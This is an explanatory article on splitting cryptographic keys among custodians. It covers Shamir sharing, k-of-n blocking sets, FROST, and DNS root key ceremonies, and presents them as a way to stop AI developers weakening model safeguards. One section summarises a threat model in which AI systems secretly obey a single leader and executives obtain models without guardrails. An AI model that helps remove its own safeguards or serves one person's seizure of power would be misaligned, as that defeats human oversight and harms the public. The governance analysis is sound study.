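# Independent custody of cryptographic keys, its use to protect AI safeguards, and its exposure to the law

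## Keys, quorums and what a custodian can prevent

Independent custody of a cryptographic key means that several people or organisations each hold a fragment of the key, which works only when enough of them agree to use it. A custodian is a person or organisation that holds a key, or a share of one, for an arrangement it does not run. The operator is the organisation that runs the protected system. Volunteers help to guard the master signing key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, in roughly this way, with the non-profit corporation ICANN as operator. The same arrangement might stop the developer of an AI model from weakening the model's safeguards without outside consent. How much protection it gives depends partly on how many custodians it takes to approve or to refuse, and partly on what courts can order those custodians to do.

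### Keys, signatures and hashes

A cryptographic key is a value, in practice a very long number, that an algorithm combines with data to protect the data or to check the protection. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (Barker, 2020), security depends on keeping the key secret, and the algorithm can be public.

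The simplest systems use one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who can do one can do the other. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The keys are mathematically related, but if they are long enough, nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one, so the public key doesn't need to be secret. It does need protection against substitution, because if an impostor puts a different public key into a verifier's software, the software will accept the impostor's signatures as genuine.

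A key pair can be used for encryption or for digital signatures. In encryption, anyone can use the public key to make a message unreadable, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. A valid signature is evidence of who signed the data and that it has not changed since, and the signer cannot easily disown it. Signing a file leaves it as readable as before, and one of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *digital signature* excludes confidentiality from what a signature provides. Barker advises against using one key pair for both encryption and signatures, since each use may weaken the other. An arrangement that both approves changes and guards an encrypted backup therefore needs two key pairs, and could set a different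 rule for each.

Signing usually starts with a hash function, which takes an input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, the hash. Nobody can feasibly construct an input to fit a chosen hash, or find two inputs that share one. A person can therefore check that a file hasn't changed by computing its hash and comparing it with one stored earlier. An AI model's file may run to hundreds of gigabytes, but the common function SHA-256 reduces it to 256 bits, which are what the signature covers. A custodian who approves a new version of the model this way can't tell from the hash what the file contains, and has to rely on someone's account of it.

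Important private keys are usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), which NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* describes as a physical device that guards keys and carries out the cryptographic processing. The device is tamper-resistant and can take in a hash and return a signature without revealing the key. This protects against someone copying the key, but not against an authorised person using the device for a bad purpose. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a compromised bank employee whose task is to sign off on high-value transactions. Even a perfect HSM would sign whatever that employee told it to, a problem that divided custody can remedy.

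### Gating, witnessing and releasing

Custodians can do three different jobs, and an arrangement that confuses them may offer much less than it seems to.

A custodian who gates an action holds something the action cannot happen without. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir described an early version, in which a company signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key would make misuse easy, but requiring all of them to take part in every cheque would be inconvenient. As a compromise, each executive gets a magnetic card with one fragment of the key. The signing machine requires any three cards, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices. The machine assembles a temporary copy of the key from the cards, signs the cheque and destroys the copy.

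A custodian who only witnesses an action has evidence of it but cannot prevent it. For example, an outside body might store the hash of a model on the day the developer finishes testing it, then recompute the hash every month from the version in use. A mismatch would reveal a change the developer had not disclosed, but the change would already have happened, and the outside body could only raise the alarm and hope that someone with power over the developer responds. People who attend a key ceremony (a scripted, witnessed and recorded session in which someone makes or uses a key) are in the same position unless the key will not work without them.

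An escrow agent is a third party that stores a deposit and releases it when agreed conditions are met. The deposit may be a software supplier's source code, which customers receive if the supplier goes out of business, or a decryption key. The agent has no say over what the depositor does day to day. An agent that releases a secret by mistake cannot take it back, whereas a gatekeeper that wrongly withholds a signature can still provide it later.

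The legal pressure a custodian faces depends on its job. Someone who wants an escrow agent's deposit needs compelled disclosure, a legal order to hand over a key, a share or a deposit. An adversary facing a gate can also seek compelled signing, an order to use a key rather than surrender it. A witness may face a demand for its records or an order to keep quiet about them. Protecting an AI model's safeguards against change is mainly a gating problem.

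### Signing sets and blocking sets

A gate usually follows a k-of-n rule: each of n custodians holds one share of the key, and any k of them can use the key together, but fewer than k cannot. Brandão and colleagues give a toy 3-of-5 example, in which someone divides a key among five friends so that any three can recover it and any two learn nothing about it.

Any group of at least k custodians is a signing set, enough to approve a change. A blocking set is a group large enough to prevent approval by refusing, and its minimum size follows from a short calculation. If b custodians refuse, n − b remain. Approval fails when those who remain number fewer than k, that is, when n − b < k. The smallest whole number b that satisfies this is n − k + 1. Add the two minimum sizes:

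k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

With nine custodians, the sum is ten for any k. The choice of k only determines how the ten is divided between approval and refusal.

| Rule | Smallest signing set | Smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

An adversary who wants to force a change through a 5 of 9 gate must win over, threaten or legally compel five custodians. A 7 of 9 gate raises that number to seven, but it also lets any three custodians block every change, including an urgent repair. The effect is the same whether those three object on principle, have lost their shares, have died or are under a court order. A 9 of 9 gate gives every custodian a veto, which Shamir warned can paralyse a group.

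Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for protecting a stored key, which makes the smallest group that can use the key the same size as the smallest group that can block its use. With five of nine, the key still works after four shares are lost, and a thief with four shares cannot recover it. That balance suits an owner who fears loss and theft about equally, but the designer of a gate around AI safeguards may fear one error more than the other. If the old safeguards stay in place when custodians refuse a change, wrongly blocking a change is often less harmful than wrongly allowing one, which favours a high k. But a refusal can also delay the repair of a broken safeguard.

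Making both compelled approval and obstruction harder requires more custodians. If either is to take seven people, the arrangement needs thirteen, because the number needed to approve and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the total. Each added custodian is another person to recruit, vet and replace, and another possible way in for an attacker. Brandão and colleagues caution that a divided scheme can have a larger attack surface than a conventional one, and that a k-of-n label alone does not establish better security. Standards for the underlying mathematics are still in preparation. NIST's *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (2026) asked for public submissions of schemes that divide signing, decryption and similar operations among several parties.

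An older puzzle, which Shamir takes from a textbook by C. L. Liu, illustrates blocking sets. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet with ordinary padlocks so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. For each group of five scientists, there must be a lock that none of them can open, and there are 462 such groups. The six scientists outside the group each get a key to that lock. If those six stay away, the lock stays shut, so each padlock corresponds to one minimal blocking set. The formula gives the same size for the set, 11 − 6 + 1 = 6.

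The n + 1 rule counts shares, so it gives the right number of people only when each person has one share. Shamir noted that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with any three shares enough to sign. The president can then sign alone, and no group can block a cheque unless the president joins it. More generally, a group can block whenever the people outside it cannot approve. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes*, a mathematical paper of 2012, defines the "dual" of an approval rule as the collection of all such blocking groups.

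The definition in *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (2012) is useful in practice because custodians who look separate may not be. Three custodians who answer to one employer amount to a single custodian with three shares, so under a 7 of 9 rule that employer alone can block every change.

### What AI safeguards are, and why some people want them out of reach

An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, often in line with a published model specification that describes how the model should behave. They also add a system prompt (a standing set of instructions), filters that screen requests and answers, logs that staff or other software review, and access rules for who may use which version. A safeguard change is any change to the weights, system prompt, filters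 or access rules that affects what the model will refuse. Developers make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as to stop a filter from blocking harmless medical questions, and a change that weakens protection can look much like one that fixes a fault.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses the worry about leaving this power with one person at length in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report starts from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced those people and obeyed one leader, openly or in secret, would remove this check, and sole access to the strongest systems would give a leader a further advantage. The report treats senior executives of AI companies as the most significant insider threat, since they may be able to demand a version of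 the model without guardrails, and it calls for security that holds against them too. Its suggestions include permissions that require several people, separate teams for separate stages of development, and a hash of the finished weights stored in several safe places, which is a witnessing measure. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that having to remove them could still deter many people, who would try to seize power only if it were easy. The argument is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and there is no past case to test it against.

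Outside custody is relevant to the weakness acknowledged in the report because an executive can dismiss an employee who withholds permission, but not a custodian who works for someone else.

Governments are the other half of the concern. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, points out that AI companies are badly placed to police what states do with their models, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to do so. The article notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and raises the question of who would refuse once software had taken over their work. In the United States, autonomous weapons fall under a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time. The article suggests limits on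 such weapons, including authorisation by several parties, but accepts that rules of this kind may slow adoption, which is a serious disadvantage for a democracy with foreign rivals. Custody raises a further difficulty, because an elected government can reasonably claim more right than a handful of private custodians to decide what a powerful system does, and it can use its courts to press that claim.

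### Four legal terms

These definitions follow American legal usage; other countries have similar powers under different names and conditions. A subpoena is a demand, backed by a court's authority, that a person testify or produce documents or objects. A warrant is a judge's authorisation for officers to search a place, seize things or arrest someone. An injunction is a court order to do or not do a particular act. Contempt is disobedience of a court order. The court can use fines or imprisonment to punish it or to try to force the person to comply.

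Subpoenas, warrants and injunctions affect a k-of-n arrangement differently. A subpoena for a share works only if the custodian obeys it, and the penalty for refusing is contempt. Officers with a warrant don't need the custodian's cooperation if they find a share written on paper, but under a 7-of-9 rule they would have to find seven shares. An injunction that forbids custodians to sign has to bind only three of the nine, because the remaining six are too few to produce a signature.

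## Splitting a key so that nobody holds the whole

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to divide it. If three custodians each held a third of the digits, any two would know most of the key and could search for the rest by trial and error. Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by dividing the key into shares so that any k of them can reconstruct it, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it. One person or machine still has the whole key when it is split and again when it is reassembled, and later methods remove both exposures.

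### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. For a 3 of n rule, the dealer, who sets up the scheme, chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, and gives each custodian a different point on the curve. A larger k needs a curve whose equation has more terms.

Suppose the secret is 13 and the rule is 3 of 5. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and forms

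f(x) = 13 + 5x + 3x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The five custodians each receive one value, for x = 1 to 5. At x = 2, for example, 13 + 10 + 12 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 1. The shares are 4, 1, 4, 13 and 11. Real keys use a prime of more than 70 digits in place of 17.

To recover the secret, three custodians multiply their shares by fixed coefficients and add the results. The coefficients depend only on which custodians take part. For custodian 1, working with custodians 2 and 3, the coefficient is (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3. The same rule gives −3 for custodian 2 and 1 for custodian 3, so the secret is

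3·4 − 3·1 + 1·4 = 13

Custodians 2, 4 and 5 would use the coefficients 9, 12 and 14. Multiplying each custodian's share by its coefficient and adding the results gives 9·1 + 12·13 + 14·11 = 319, which also leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17.

Now suppose that only custodians 1 and 2 pool their shares. They know that the secret equals 3·4 − 3·1 + y, or 9 + y, where y is custodian 3's share. Each possible value of y, from 0 to 16, gives a different secret. Because the dealer chose the 5 and the 3 at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not help the two custodians. The secrecy depends on that randomness, since anyone who could predict those numbers could work out the secret from a single share.

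### Removing the dealer

The dealer has to know the key to divide it, and nobody can prove afterwards that the dealer kept no copy. If an AI developer creates the key and hands out the shares, the custodians must trust its claim that it cannot sign alone. The key is exposed again when the custodians use it. Whoever controls Shamir's cheque-signing machine could save the machine's temporary copy of the key. An HSM, like those unlocked by the DNS root's smart cards, makes that harder, but the complete key still exists inside the device.

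Plain sharing also gives custodians no way to detect a false share. If custodian 3 hands in 5 instead of 4, the group computes 14 instead of 13. Only custodian 3 knows to subtract 1 to get the right answer.

Verifiable secret sharing deals with false shares. In a method that the cryptographer Paul Feldman published in 1987, the dealer publishes test values made from powers of a fixed number. For the example, take powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat after exactly 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8 raised to each of the three numbers in the formula:

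8¹³ = 30, 8⁵ = 14, 8³ = 100 (modulo 103)

Custodian 2, whose share is 1, computes 8¹ = 8 and compares it with 30 × 14² × 100⁴, which also leaves 8. A false share of 2 would have given 64. With numbers this small, anyone could list the 17 powers and find the secret, but with full-size numbers, working back from the published number to the secret should be infeasible. The number 30 is also the public key for the private key 13, so publishing it reveals nothing meant to stay secret.

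The dealer still knows the key. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every custodian do a fifth of the job:

1. Each custodian picks a secret number and two random ones, and forms a parabola from them.
2. Each custodian privately sends every other custodian one point on that parabola, and publishes the test values.
3. Each custodian checks the points it receives and adds them to its own. The total is its share.

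If the five secret numbers are 2, 9, 4, 14 and 1, they add up to 30, which is 13 modulo 17. The totals are therefore shares of 13, although nobody has computed that sum. Anyone can work out the public key, 30, by multiplying the five published values modulo 103 (64 × 76 × 79 × 34 × 8).

Custodians who publish last can cheat unless the protocol prevents it. Under a 7 of 9 rule, three colluders could wait for the other six to publish and then choose a value that cancels theirs, so that only the colluders know the private key for the resulting public key. The six honest custodians would hold too few points to expose the fraud. Protocols prevent this by requiring each custodian to prove that it knows the number behind its published value. The operator may also, in effect, become the dealer again if all the custodians run a program that it supplied and none of them has examined it.

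### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature scheme removes the second exposure. Each custodian uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a prominent design, FROST. The document, RFC 9591, was produced for the Internet Research Task Force and is informational, not an internet standard.

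FROST builds on Schnorr signatures, which suit key splitting because signing uses the private key only by multiplying it and adding the result. A single signer picks a random number r and publishes R, which is 8 to the power r in the example. The signer then hashes R together with the public key and the message to get a number c, and computes z = r + c × (private key). The signature is the pair R and z.

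Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can produce the same thing jointly. Suppose they pick the random numbers 2, 8 and 5, which add up to 15. They publish 8 to the power of each, and the product of those values is R = 8¹⁵ = 66. Suppose the hash gives c = 6. Each custodian multiplies its share by its coefficient and by 6, then adds its random number:

- Custodian 1: 2 + 6 × 3 × 4 = 74, which leaves 6.
- Custodian 2: 8 − 6 × 3 × 1 = −10, which leaves 7.
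- Custodian 3: 5 + 6 × 1 × 4 = 29, which leaves 12.

The three results add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17, so z = 8. A verifier computes 8⁸ and R × (public key)ᶜ, which is 66 × 30⁶. Both equal 61 modulo 103, so the signature is valid, and nobody has computed the private key.

In the full protocol, each custodian picks two random numbers. In the first round, it sends their public counterparts to a coordinator. In the second, the coordinator sends every custodian the message and the list of those public values, and each custodian returns a partial signature. A hash of the message and the list determines how each custodian combines its two numbers. This prevents an attacker from opening many signing sessions at once and combining the partial signatures into a signature on a message that nobody approved. Each custodian must use its random numbers only once, because anyone who sees two partial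 signatures based on the same numbers may be able to solve for that custodian's share of the key.

The developer could act as coordinator, since the coordinator cannot forge a signature without enough custodians, but it could then stall the process. If a participant drops out halfway, the others have to start again with a replacement. RFC 9591 does not cover key generation, except in an appendix that describes a trusted dealer. In an arrangement that follows only the RFC, one party may therefore still know the whole key at some point.

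### Weak curves and post-quantum signatures

Splitting a key does not protect against someone who can compute the private key from the public one, because that person doesn't need the custodians. The risk became more pressing in December 2026. Connolly and colleagues designed FROST to work with any suitable mathematical group, but the versions in the RFC all use elliptic curves, mostly with keys of about 256 bits.

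On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

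The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on 2 December, and outsiders have tried to infer from it which algorithms are at risk. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes its list of algorithms to look for, which includes the EdDSA signature family and elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the list would look much the same without a new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that the curve P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably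 cooked*, names FROST among the tools whose safety is now in question, and warns that no public paper describes the problem.

Nobody outside a small group can say how serious the weakness is, but there is little reason for a new custody arrangement to rely on elliptic curves. NIST (2026) has urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

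NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic raised concern about the standard by publishing a new quantum attack on lattices of this kind. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different foundations, and building systems that can change algorithms quickly. To change algorithms in a custody arrangement, the check must have a safe way to accept a new public key.

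Dividing an ML-DSA key is harder than dividing a Schnorr key. An ML-DSA signer produces candidate signatures and throws away those that would leak information about the key. Custodians would have to do this jointly, without showing one another the rejected candidates.

By autumn 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary write-ups in response to its call for threshold schemes. They include FROST, three versions of threshold ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), schemes for other post-quantum signatures, and a method of distributed key generation for both elliptic curves and lattices. The Mithril and TALUS teams indicated that patents might apply. The next stage is full submissions with open-source code and test results, but NIST had not confirmed the deadlines. After that, NIST plans a period of public analysis and a report that may recommend further steps, so a standard for threshold ML-DSA is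 not close. Even NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures, released in August 2022, are still a draft.

Brandao (2025), in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, explained that submitters to the call must prove their schemes secure against participants who break the protocol's rules, and must give technical arguments for security against an adversary who chooses whom to corrupt as events unfold. Someone who studies the custodians before deciding whom to bribe, sue or threaten is an adversary of the second type.

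### One joint signature or several separate ones

Custodians can also each hold a separate key instead of a share of one key. Each of nine custodians creates its own key pair. The check holds all nine public keys and accepts a change only if it carries valid signatures from seven of the custodians. This needs no dealer or joint key generation, and it works with any signature algorithm, including standard ML-DSA. Custodians can use HSMs from different manufacturers, or even different algorithms, so that one flaw does not expose every key.

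The compactness of a threshold signature, the usual argument for using one, hardly matters for an AI model. It matters on a blockchain, where every byte costs money, but seven ML-DSA signatures at the highest security level add only about 32 kilobytes to a model's file, which is negligible.

A more important difference is what outsiders can learn. A list of separate signatures shows who approved a change. If the change removed a vital safeguard, the public knows which seven custodians to question, and the other two can show that they did not sign. A plain threshold signature looks the same whichever seven took part, and even if a single person made it with a complete copy of the key. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm from the signature that a 7 of 9 rule exists, and have to trust the records of the key ceremony.

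The same anonymity may protect custodians from anyone who wants to punish them for approving a change or put pressure on them for refusing one. A list of individual signatures shows who approved, whereas a threshold signature does not reveal the names. The coordinator and the other signers will usually still know who took part, however, and their records may be open to a subpoena. Anonymity also helps less when the names of all nine custodians are public, since an adversary can approach all of them. Cryptographers have designed compromises in which the signature hides the signers from the public but the holder of a separate tracing key can identify them, so that key also needs a trustworthy custodian.

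Separate signatures currently look like the better choice for a gate around AI safeguards. They are available in post-quantum form, and they let outsiders confirm the rule and see who used it. Their main practical drawback is that someone has to change the list of public keys inside the check when a custodian leaves, and an attacker who could make that change could install seven keys of their own. Threshold signatures avoid this because the group can change while its public key stays the same.

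### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, voided an election in 2025 because it could not decrypt the result without every key holder. IACR (2025) held the online vote from 17 October to 16 November to fill three director and four officer positions. Its voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and decrypting the result required parts from all three trustees. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The association called it "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and reran the election from 21 November to 20 December.

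The association had chosen a 3 of 3 rule so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, each trustee had generated their own key pair. Unless trustees also give each other shares of their private keys, as in full distributed key generation, nobody else can rebuild a missing one. Speakers on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) said that Helios itself did not support k of n rules, though modified versions did.

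For the second vote, the association announced a 2 of 3 rule and written procedures for handling keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Abdalla was the association's president, and that post was among the seven up for election, so he was less of an outsider than a custodian ideally would be. Readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that the new rule gave up the original protection, because two trustees could now collude. One commenter proposed a 3 of 5 rule, which tolerates the loss of two keys and still protects against collusion by any two trustees.

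The risk grows with the number of custodians. If each has a 2% chance of losing its share in a given year, independently of the others, a 9 of 9 key has about a one in six chance of becoming unusable within the year, and a 7 of 9 key about one in 1,600. IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if custodians lose the key to an AI model's safeguards, the developer cannot make any approved change until someone replaces the public key in the check, which a well-built gate is designed to make difficult.

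### Refreshing shares and replacing custodians

Shares become riskier with age. A thief who steals one share a year from a 3-of-5 arrangement has the key after three years. To prevent this, custodians can refresh their shares from time to time, replacing every share without changing the key.

They do it by adding a second curve that passes through zero at x = 0, which leaves the secret where it was. In the example, the added curve could be 4x + x²:

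| Custodian | Old share | Added value | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

The first three new shares give 3·9 − 3·13 + 1·8 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. A thief with the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 and the new share of custodian 3 would get 3·4 − 3·1 + 1·8 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17 and useless. In practice, every custodian contributes a random curve of this kind, so that nobody knows the sum of the curves, and publishes test values to prove that the contributed curve passes through zero.

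A related procedure hands the key to a different group. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 multiply their old shares by their coefficients, which gives 12, 14 and 4. These add up to 30, which is 13 modulo 17. Each of the three then divides its number among the new custodians with a fresh curve, and each new custodian adds up what it receives. The new group can have a different size and a different k, so a 3 of 5 arrangement can become 7 of 9. The private and public keys stay the same, so the check needs no update, but it also cannot detect the handover. Any signing set could pass the key to a group of its own choosing, or lower k to one, and later signatures would not reveal the change.

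Both procedures depend on custodians destroying their old shares, because those shares are still points on the old curve, and any three of them still give 13. It is enough for a blocking set, such as three custodians under a 7 of 9 rule, to destroy its shares from a given period. But nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a number, and backups are easy to forget. Seven former custodians who kept their shares from the same period could sign without the consent of anyone now in the group, for as long as the check accepts the old public key.

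## The DNS root key ceremonies and the limits of the volunteers' power

Since 2010, ICANN has relied on outside volunteers to help guard the DNS root key. Four times a year, a few of them normally travel to a secure facility in the United States for a key ceremony. The volunteers cannot use the root key by themselves, and they cannot stop ICANN's staff from using it if ICANN invokes its disaster procedure, although popular accounts describe them as holding the keys to the internet.

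### What the root key signs

A resolver is a server or program that looks up domain names for users' devices. Internet providers and companies such as Google and Cloudflare run resolvers, and many home routers contain one. To find www.example.org, a resolver starts at the root of the DNS, which lists the servers responsible for .org and every other top-level domain. The .org servers then direct it to the servers for example.org. The original DNS had no strong protection against forged answers, so engineers later added digital signatures at each level, in a set of extensions called DNSSEC.

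Each level authenticates the one below by publishing a signed hash of that level's public key. To check a domain's key, a resolver uses the hash published by the domain's parent. In a talk for network operators, *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS*, the volunteer Hugo Salgado describes the root as the last parent (Salgado, 2026). Because no level above the root can authenticate its key, resolvers must hold a copy of it in advance, known as a trust anchor. They reject signatures that should lead back to that key but don't. Resolvers are therefore the check in this arrangement, and ICANN does not run most of them.

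The root has two key pairs. Verisign, the American company that maintains the file listing the top-level domains, signs that file every day with a zone signing key, which it replaces each quarter. The volunteers help to guard the other, the key signing key or root key. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), ICANN may use the root key only to sign the root's short list of public keys, which includes Verisign's current one. IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the older name for the functions that ICANN now performs through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which uses ICANN's staff and buildings.

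The root key signs so little that it can stay offline for nearly the whole year. Because Verisign signs the root's contents with its own key, the volunteers have no control over them. If ICANN approved the removal of a country's domain, Verisign could publish the change in the next daily signing without any volunteer taking part.

### A ceremony from request to signed response

ICANN has two key management facilities, on opposite coasts of the United States, and normally uses them in turn. Ceremony 62 took place in El Segundo, California, in August 2026. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* gives its purpose as signing the keys for the last quarter of the year and destroying two HSMs. An ordinary ceremony has six main steps:

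1. Verisign sends ICANN a key signing request, which contains the lists of keys for the coming quarter. Staff confirm the request's hash with Verisign by phone or another separate channel, in case an intruder has substituted a different request.
2. A Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness, both members of staff, open the safe room together.
3. Two more members of staff, the Safe Security Controllers, open the safes. One safe contains the HSMs and the other contains the volunteers' deposit boxes.
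4. At least three of the site's seven Crypto Officers, who are volunteers, unlock their boxes with physical keys that they have brought with them. Each box contains credentials, such as a smart card, in a numbered tamper-evident bag.
5. The officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. The third card activates it.
6. Staff load the request from removable media, since the signing computer has no network connection. The software checks that Verisign holds the matching private keys, the HSM signs the lists, and staff send the signed response back to Verisign.

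This takes at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold two roles. IANA puts the chance of finding a colluding group at less than one in a million. The officers also have to enter a PIN if the HSM requires one, but IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every smart card. Anyone with three of the cards and access to the HSM can therefore activate the key.

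At least three officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active. They watch the staff follow the script and can then tell their own communities whether the ceremony went properly. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a typical ceremony lasts three to four hours, and ICANN invites more than three officers in case flights are delayed.

The signed response covers a whole quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days. Each slot has its own list of keys and its own signature, which lasts 21 days and so overlaps with the next. Verisign publishes the signed lists in order without needing the root key again. The officers can refuse only at the ceremony, because Verisign leaves with every signature it needs for the next three months.

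Cameras and access logs record what happens in the facility. The Administrator keeps a written record and copies the computer's logs onto at least two portable devices. ICANN keeps audit data for at least a year on site and ten more in an archive, and publishes the scripts, logs and photographs. An accounting firm independent of ICANN and Verisign audits the operation every year. IANA (2026) announced that the audit for the period ending 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. These results are good evidence that staff follow ICANN's procedures, but the procedures include ways to proceed without the volunteers, and a compliance audit would not necessarily treat the use of those ways as a fault.

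### The seven people who protect the backup

If every HSM failed, ICANN would need its encrypted backups of the root key, which staff keep in the safes at both facilities. A separate group of seven volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, holds shares of the key that decrypts the backups. Five of the seven must combine their shares to recover that key.

These volunteers hold actual cryptographic shares of the key, on cards they keep outside ICANN's buildings. IANA suggests a deposit box at a local bank. Every year, each holder typically sends ICANN a photograph of the card with a secret phrase ICANN has supplied, which shows that the picture is recent. If more than one card goes missing, ICANN starts planning to divide the key again. Five of the seven shares are needed to reconstruct the key, so planning starts when one more loss would make that impossible.

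A Crypto Officer, by contrast, keeps only the physical key to a box. The card itself stays in ICANN's safe.

| | Crypto Officers | Recovery Key Share Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14, seven for each site | 7 |
| What each one keeps | A physical key to a deposit box in ICANN's safe | A smart card with a share of the backup's decryption key |
| Rule | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Smallest blocking set | 5 at each site | 3 |
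| Usual duties | One or two ceremonies a year | Yearly proof of possession, and a visit every five years to test or update the card |
| Term | ICANN may retire them after five years | No fixed limit |

Neither group can sign anything by itself. Even acting together, all fourteen Crypto Officers could not reach the boxes their keys open unless staff opened the building and the safes. Five share holders could rebuild the decryption key, but ICANN would still hold the encrypted copies.

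Backups may be less well protected with ICANN's newer HSMs, made by Thales. The key that protects these backups also follows a 5 of 7 rule, but under the practice statement, either share holders or Crypto Officers can rebuild it. If the officers' credentials are enough, everything needed to restore a backup could be inside ICANN's own safes.

### Recruitment, pay and dismissal

ICANN chooses the volunteers, whom it calls Trusted Community Representatives. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, sound judgement and an understanding of the DNS as qualifications, and excludes anyone from an organisation affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. ICANN also aims to choose people from a variety of regions and cultures. Anyone can submit a statement of interest, and ICANN keeps about ten vetted people in reserve. It selected 35 people in its first call, in 2010.

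The background check covers at least the past three years. ICANN confirms previous employment, references and the candidate's highest or most relevant degree, and looks at financial records where national law allows. It repeats the check at least every five years. Grounds for rejection include false statements, very poor references and signs of financial irresponsibility. Such a check may catch someone who is dishonest or easy to bribe, but it isn't designed to find out whether a candidate would stand up to ICANN or a government.

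The volunteers receive no salary, but they can ask ICANN for support that covers flights, accommodation and a stipend. They must keep their travel documents valid, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* warns that an emergency ceremony might take place only 48 to 72 hours after it is announced.

ICANN may dismiss a Crypto Officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year. It may also require an officer to retire after five years, though it replaces no more than one officer for that reason at each scheduled ceremony. The slow turnover preserves experience and would keep ICANN from using retirement to replace a whole group at once. But although the volunteers do not work for ICANN, it still decides who joins, and an officer who stayed away in protest for a year would give it grounds for dismissal.

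### Whether the volunteers control the root

ICANN publishes the names and countries of the 21 volunteers, along with the records of their ceremonies. As the table shows, the volunteers can't sign anything alone. Even so, the idea that a handful of people control the internet persists. The summary of a news article, *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026), calls the volunteers "the secret group that keeps the internet secure". In a post about the article, Branscombe wrote of having expected a plea to bust the myths of the "seven keys of the Internet".

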